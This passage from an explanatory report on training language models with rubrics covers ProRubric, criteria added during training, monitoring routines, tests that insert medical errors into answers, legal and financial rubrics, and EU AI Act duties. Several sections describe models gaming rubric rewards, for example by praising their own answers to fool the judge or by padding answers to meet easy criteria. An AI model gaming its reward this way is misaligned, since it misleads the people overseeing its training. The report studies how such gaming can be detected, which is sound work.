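In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to this, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to omissions in the rubric. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, scores groups of criteria all-or-nothing and includes failure clauses. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. For triage, the groups follow the stages of the decision: ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go.

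The all-or-nothing rule changes what the model gains from improving on a single criterion. If the model meets the criteria independently, the gain is proportional to:

weight of the group × probability that the answer meets all the other criteria in the group

If the model meets two of a group's three criteria 50% and 20% of the time, improving on the third adds only a tenth as much reward as it would if the model always met the other two. The model therefore gains more by meeting every criterion in one group than by meeting only the easy criteria in several.

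When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," a model trained on the ordinary sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text. The ProRubric model's reply was half as long and met both criteria.

On HealthBench's consensus criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 29.5 after ordinary training and 45.8 with ProRubric. The 4B model scored 26.0 and 36.8, both well below its original 54.1. In a separate set of runs, ordinary training cut the 4B model's score from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 updates. With ProRubric, the score was still 50.3 after 50 updates but fell to 35.3 by the end of training.

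The researchers tested several other explanations. Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. A stronger KL penalty restored the score only when the model had almost stopped learning. Training the model to imitate the example answers that come with the same rubrics gave a score of 66.3, so the questions did not cause the drop.

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum is part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may account for the rest, and a developer has reason to fix both. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. It also has the judge check several requirements at once, which is when judges most often give false credit.

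### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training cannot anticipate every habit that the model will develop. One example is self-praise, where an answer announces that its advice is highly relevant and the judge believes it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, update the rubrics as these habits appear:

1. For each question, the current model and an earlier version both write answers.
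2. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and turns the important differences into new criteria. Its instructions are to separate helpful answers from ones that game the system.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the answers with the old and new criteria together, and the training algorithm updates the model.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions and on expert science and mathematics questions. They tested the results on other questions, scored with human-written rubrics, and on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with another model's.

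| Rubrics used in training | General questions | Expert questions | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Synthesised | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 39.7 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus criteria added during training | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

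The added criteria helped on every measure, but most of the AlpacaEval gain disappeared after the correction for length, and fixed general criteria did equally well there. Human-written rubrics beat synthesised ones by about two points on both sets of questions, unlike in the HealthBench experiments. The test rubrics came from the same human-written collections as the training rubrics, which gave the human-written rubrics an advantage.

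The researchers prove that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. This supports adding correct criteria. Some of the added criteria addressed gaming, such as one against listing too many items, but the researchers did not measure whether exploitation fell. The model that compares answers may use only their differences, so it would miss a dangerous error that both answers make. All of these runs started from human-written rubrics, so they do not show how well the method repairs synthesised ones.

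*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric generator alongside the model, so that the criteria get harder as the answers improve. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, the research agent DR Tulu adds negative rules whenever its developers' system detects a new form of hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, and developers can combine it with any of these methods.

### A monitoring routine

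Bansal and colleagues point out that the training rubric's own score is bound to rise, so it can't show whether the model has improved. The following routine combines checks from the experiments above:

1. Before training, set aside about 300 questions with expert-written criteria that the training rubrics do not include. Add extra emergencies, and save the original model's answers.
2. Check the model every 20 to 25 updates from the start. In medicine, most of the damage can happen within the first 50.
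3. Grade the answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The warning sign is that the stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises.
4. Have two judges compare the answers with the original model's answers without a rubric, and rate factual correctness separately from length and style.
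5. Track cheap signals, including answer length, repeated phrases and the log-probability gap. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* also tracks the share of scores that are 0 or at least 0.99. In repeated rounds of training, this share passed the researchers' limit of 15% one round before performance collapsed, but the limit may not suit other tasks.
6. Read high-scoring answers from early and late in the run. If the late ones share a new habit, count how often it occurs.
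7. Have an expert grade a sample, including answers on which all the judges agree, because the judges may share a mistake.
8. If the stronger judge's score or the rubric-free ratings fall at two checks in a row, stop and return to the best earlier checkpoint. Test that checkpoint on questions that played no part in choosing it.

The extra judging is affordable. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run needed about a million judge calls, while grading 300 answers at each of 19 checks takes 5,700. If the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per call, which is roughly the price ratio of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-4o-mini, the checks add about 11% to the judging bill.

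The pattern of scores indicates what to repair before training continues:

| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises, but a stronger judge's score with the same rubric falls | False credit | The judge, or the wording of the criteria it gets wrong |
| Both judges' rubric scores rise, but rubric-free ratings fall | Missing criteria, or easy criteria that offset critical ones | The rubric's content, and how the program combines the criteria |
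| All the model judges report progress, but experts do not | Mistakes that the models share | The facts in the rubrics and the test, with experts' help |

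## Deciding on use in medicine, law and finance

An average score is a poor guide when a single wrong answer can injure a patient, bankrupt a saver or cause a tenant to miss the deadline for an appeal. The user often can't spot the mistake, and some of the harm is permanent. Before using rubric-based training in these fields, a developer needs to know how often a serious error leaves the score unchanged.

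### Scoring answers that contain known errors

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with medical hallucinations, which they define as false statements that sound convincing. They began with 490 pairs of answers from the existing MedHallu dataset. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a hallucination. Three judges scored the pairs with three kinds of rubric. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

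| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic rubric for all questions | 58.3% | 64.9% | 79.4% |
| *OpenRubrics* (abstract criteria for each question) | 62.6% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| *RubricHub* (detailed criteria for each question) | 78.5% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

With the generic rubric, the judge checks whether the answer is medically accurate, which helps only if the judge knows the medicine. On the hardest pairs, Qwen3-14B scored 39.7% with this rubric, worse than guessing, because the false answers tended to sound confident. The *RubricHub* criteria include the facts, so even the weaker judges did well. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, GPT-4.1's score on the hardest pairs fell from 79.2% to 66.2%, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39.0%.

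These conditions were unusually favourable to *RubricHub*. Its generator received text from the research abstract that the correct answer came from, and a small model that only compared each answer with that text did almost as well.

For a more realistic test, the researchers inserted errors into ordinary answers:

1. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks.
2. Two models independently decided which of 13 error types would fit each answer. The researchers used a type only if both models agreed.
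3. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite inserted one error without seeing the rubric and left the rest of the answer as it was.
4. A program checked the size of the edit. Another model confirmed that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment.
5. The benchmark's usual judge scored both versions with the same rubric.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the edited HealthBench answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one answer about a child's ear infection, the edit replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children.

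Most of the inserted errors did not lower the score:

| Benchmark | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Physicians wrote the rubrics for both HealthBench tests, so expert-written criteria do not solve the problem. The Professional rubrics did worst, probably because they average about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. Ties were also the most common result when the researchers regraded a set of HealthBench answers with Gemini-3.1-Pro and GLM 5.2.

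The results varied greatly by type of error. These HealthBench figures include the share of reviews in which the reviewer said the error could change the patient's care. Each share is based on only 18 reviews.

| Inserted error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Could change care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% |
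| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 94% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% |

Even the 19.9% for wrong doses may be too high. Scores rose for 11.6% of the answers with a wrong dose, which suggests that some of the score changes were random variation in the judge's scoring. If that variation raises and lowers scores equally often, the wrong dose itself lowered the score in only about 8% of cases.

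### Why a false addition can keep full marks

An inserted error lowers the score only if it changes the verdict on at least one criterion. Suppose the rubric for the ear infection has the criterion "Recommends a medicine for pain and fever". The answer with aspirin meets it, just as the original did. The aspirin answer would fail a criterion that names acetaminophen or ibuprofen, but an answer that recommends ibuprofen at ten times the right dose would still meet it.

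A rubric's writer can anticipate that a patient with chest pain needs urgent care, but can't list every wrong number, made-up study or unsupported diagnosis that an answer might add. Farrow and colleagues reported that adding unrelated criteria didn't help either.

They didn't train a model, but if two answers that differ only in a dose get the same reward, training won't discourage the wrong dose. The model can still earn more reward by adding content that meets other criteria.

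The researchers tried two remedies. The first added their error types to the rubric as criteria. On a subset of HealthBench, the judge then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it also marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

The second remedy was a program that split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The researchers applied it to 380 pairs in which the rubric had given the same score to the original answer and the version with an inserted error. The program picked out the error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were actually wrong.

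Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain such an error. At these rates, the program would flag about 39 of them and 525 of the 950 sound answers, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. That is too many false alarms to penalize flagged answers automatically in training, but the program could still help choose which answers an expert reads.

### How one outdated dose becomes a habit

Some errors start in the rubric, and training then rewards them. In an invented example, a guideline used to allow people over 65 to take up to 4 grams of a painkiller a day, but a new edition has lowered the limit to 3 grams. Most of the text the models learned from gives the old limit, so the rubric may reward answers that give it too.

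| Stage | What happens | What an ordinary check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Physicians approve "State the maximum daily dose for the person's age" | Sound advice |
| Rubric | The generator writes "States that the maximum is 4 grams a day" | A clear criterion that tests one thing |
| Model review | A second model, which learned the same limit, approves the criterion | Agreement |
| Scoring | The judge passes answers that say 4 grams and fails those that say 3 | Consistent verdicts |
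| Training | Answers that say 4 grams become more common | A rising reward |
| Testing | The same generator writes the test rubrics | A rising test score |

The principle is correct, but the generator introduces an error when it supplies the number. In Lyu and colleagues' procedure, about 11 of the 23 principles retrieved for a typical question come from the 88 that concern particular tasks. Each task principle is therefore retrieved, on average, for about one question in eight, or 2,100 of their 16,872. If the generator turned this principle into a dose criterion half the time, about 1,000 rubrics could contain the old dose limit.

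Suppose the trained model writes eight answers for a 70-year-old user. Five give the old limit of 4 grams, and the other three give the new limit or tell the user to check with a pharmacist. If the answers are otherwise equally good, each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three gets −1.29. Training therefore discourages both the correct limit and the sensible advice to check. Eventually the model states the old limit without a caveat, and it may also leave out caveats on questions that had no such rubric.

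### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

Human labels contain mistakes too, but random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair gives the new limit while the other gives the old one. If people choose wrongly at random 20% of the time, about 800 labels favour the right dose and 200 favour the wrong one. The signal is weaker than it would be without mistakes, but it still favours the right dose. If 1,000 rubrics all require the old limit of 4 grams, every comparison favours the wrong dose, and more rubrics from the same generator would repeat the error.

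People can also repeat the same mistake. Doctors who trained before the guideline changed might prefer the old dose, and OpenAI's annotators favoured a US hotline number for users everywhere. Models are more prone to repeated mistakes because one model can write every rubric, and a second model often shares the first one's errors.

A written criterion is much easier to correct than a preference label. Once somebody learns that a 4-gram dose limit has changed, a program can search the rubrics for "4 grams", "4,000 mg" and similar phrases. To find the preference labels that depended on the dose, a developer would have to reread the answers. To correct a model already trained with the rubrics, the developer also needs a record of which rubrics went into which training run, and must then retrain the model.

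### Criteria with a source and a date

The search for "4 grams" depends on somebody noticing that the limit has changed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by linking every criterion that states a medical claim to a specific version of a source and the passage that supports it. When a new edition appears, a program can list every criterion that cites the old one.

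The benchmark has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. Physicians write each case, its rubric and the initial supporting evidence. A model then compares each criterion with a controlled collection of sources and labels it "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch". Physicians review each finding, and revised rubrics go through the check again. The mismatch label matters because an accurate quotation can concern the wrong patients. For example, a dose for adults would not support a criterion about a child.

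The benchmark's results also suggest why a model shouldn't choose the sources on its own. Ten models each correctly answered 311 to 318 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. But when they received a laboratory report without a stated clinical question, they earned on average only 16.5% of the points for stating the applicable rule and naming its source. Although these models were answering questions rather than writing rubrics, a rubric generator also has to identify which rules apply, and it may fail to do so even if it can answer questions about them correctly.

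Zhao and colleagues also give no points for an item if the answer makes any safety-critical error listed for that item. The materials are in Chinese, and a developer elsewhere would need local sources.

### The same question under different laws

Legal rules vary by place. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. If the generator writes one country's deadline into the rubric, the trained model learns to give that deadline to everyone. A better rubric would reward asking where the tenant lives or stating which country's law the answer describes.

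In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had lawyers and doctoral students with the national legal qualification write rubrics for Chinese legal questions. The experts first agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, including missing facts, urgent deadlines and differences between jurisdictions. They then wrote general criteria from these standards and specific ones for each question. This resembles having a model write rubrics from principles, except that people both set the standards and wrote the criteria.

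The finished test has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, an average of 19 per question. About a third of the criteria concern legal accuracy and another third concern reasoning, while 4% concern ethics and safety. Each criterion must be legally correct, test one thing and make sense without outside material.

This work cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, because three experts worked on each question in turn and were each paid $44.10 to $73.50. The average of $177 per question is roughly 80 times what Lyu and colleagues paid for physicians' corrections, although it includes writing a reference answer. At this rate, 7,034 legal questions would cost more than $1.2 million. A developer could more easily afford to have lawyers write the shared standards and check the criteria that state the law.

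Chen and colleagues also tested the rubrics on three Qwen3 models of different sizes. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or if the scores were too similar, they used an AI-assisted workflow to find and fix faults in the rubric, and legal experts reviewed the changes. The researchers discarded questions that still didn't separate the models. This may have removed some questions that all three models got wrong in the same way, and those could be among the most useful for safety.

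### Leaving financial facts in the documents

Contribution limits, tax rates and product terms can change every year, so a financial rubric that states them goes out of date quickly. Bansal and colleagues' system partly avoids this because it trains only the model that rewords the search. A separate, unchanged model writes the answer from the documents. When a limit changes, the firm can replace the document without rewriting the rubric.

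The reward also discourages rewordings that lose a date. A program multiplies the search part of the reward by:

0.4 + 0.6 × min(1, (0.5 × intent + 0.5 × entity) / 0.8)

Here "intent" is the share of the question's content words that the rewording keeps, and "entity" is the share of its names, numbers and dates. Suppose a customer asks, "What is the 2026 contribution limit for a retirement account?" and the model drops "2026" when it rewords the question. It keeps four of the five content words but not the one entity, so the multiplier is 0.7. The model loses 30% of this part of the reward for a search that might return last year's limit.

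The rubric's four criteria apply only to the rewording, which should keep the intended question, keep the important names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed. An adviser would have to check separately whether the final answer suits the customer, who might follow correct general advice and still lose money because the answer ignored a debt. The experiments used general questions, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

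### Rare cases and disputed standards

Rare situations need their own checks. If a dangerous drug interaction matters in one of every 2,000 questions, there is a 95% chance that a random sample of 100 rubrics will include none for those questions. Experts should list dangerous situations first and then look for questions about them. If no principle covers a situation, they can write the rubric themselves or leave the question out of training.

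Some criteria involve a choice as well as a fact. The reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' experiment agreed about every wrong dose but disagreed about most of the answers that sent someone to emergency care unnecessarily. They were also divided over an invented study that supported a true figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent.

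More evidence won't fully settle how cautious a model should be, because unnecessary doctor's visits take patients' time and money, while missed emergencies can kill. Lawyers, clients and courts may also disagree about how much risk a legal answer should recommend. A financial firm might put less weight on fees than its customers would. A developer that lets a model set these balances adopts whatever standards the model learned, which nobody has clearly decided on. The developer should name who made each choice and let the people it affects comment.

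### What the official rules require

The EU's AI Act regulates the data used in "high-risk" systems. Article 10, as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 10*), requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for examining it for bias. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Rubrics from one country could therefore be a problem for a system sold in another.

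Although Article 10 doesn't mention rubrics or rewards, a provider has good reason to treat rubrics as part of its labelling, because a judge's verdict serves as a label in training. The Act's documentation rules also support this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page, in the version from before the July amendments, lists the origin of the data, the labelling procedures and what the system is designed to optimise. For a rubric-trained model, a useful record would include the principles, the generator and judge, the sources, and the names of the reviewers.

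These requirements do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the rules because technical standards and national oversight were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says Annex III also covers the administration of justice. A chatbot that explains tenancy rights or retirement accounts doesn't clearly fall under the administration of justice or credit assessment, so Article 10 may not cover some harmful uses.

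General chat models have had separate obligations since August 2025. Whether Article 10 also applies to a chat system depends mainly on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes those uses. A company that adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose could also take on the provider's duties.

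The EU's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Still, Jones Day expects market authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

Intended use is also central in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general chat model not intended for this would usually fall outside those rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

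### Which criteria need an expert

A developer can test a set of rubrics before training by inserting known errors into good answers, as Farrow and colleagues did. They produced almost 14,000 pairs of original and altered answers for $1,136 in model fees, or about 8 cents a pair. If inserting a wrong dose rarely lowers an answer's score, the developer should add a separate check of doses or leave questions about doses out of training.

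After training, experts also have to read the model's answers. If they find no dangerous advice in its answers to 300 randomly chosen emergency questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 100,000 emergency questions a year would lead to 1,000 dangerous answers. Whether 300 is enough depends on how many people will use the model and whether a professional reviews its answers first.

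The table assumes that members of the public will read the answers directly.

| Type of criterion | Who should write or approve it | Evidence to collect before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Format, length, language and tone | A model can write it, and people check a sample | The judge's verdicts match people's on that sample |
| Asking for missing facts, such as age or country | A model can write it from principles that experts approved | The trained model asks when a necessary fact is missing and doesn't ask when it has enough |
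| Doses, medical thresholds, legal deadlines and tax limits | A model can draft it, but it needs a current source for the right place and group of people, and an expert confirms that the source applies | Inserted wrong numbers lower the reward, and experts find the trained model's numbers correct |
| Emergencies, unsafe treatments and steps that could cost someone their rights or savings | At least two experts approve it and record any disagreement | Experts compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without knowing which is which, and find no increase in serious errors |
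| How much caution or financial risk is acceptable | Named people who are accountable for the choice, after hearing from those it affects | Experts and users from the places where the model will operate review difficult cases |
| Rare situations that no principle covers | An expert writes it, or the developer leaves the question out of training | The trained model recognises the situation in a targeted test and refers the user to a suitable professional |
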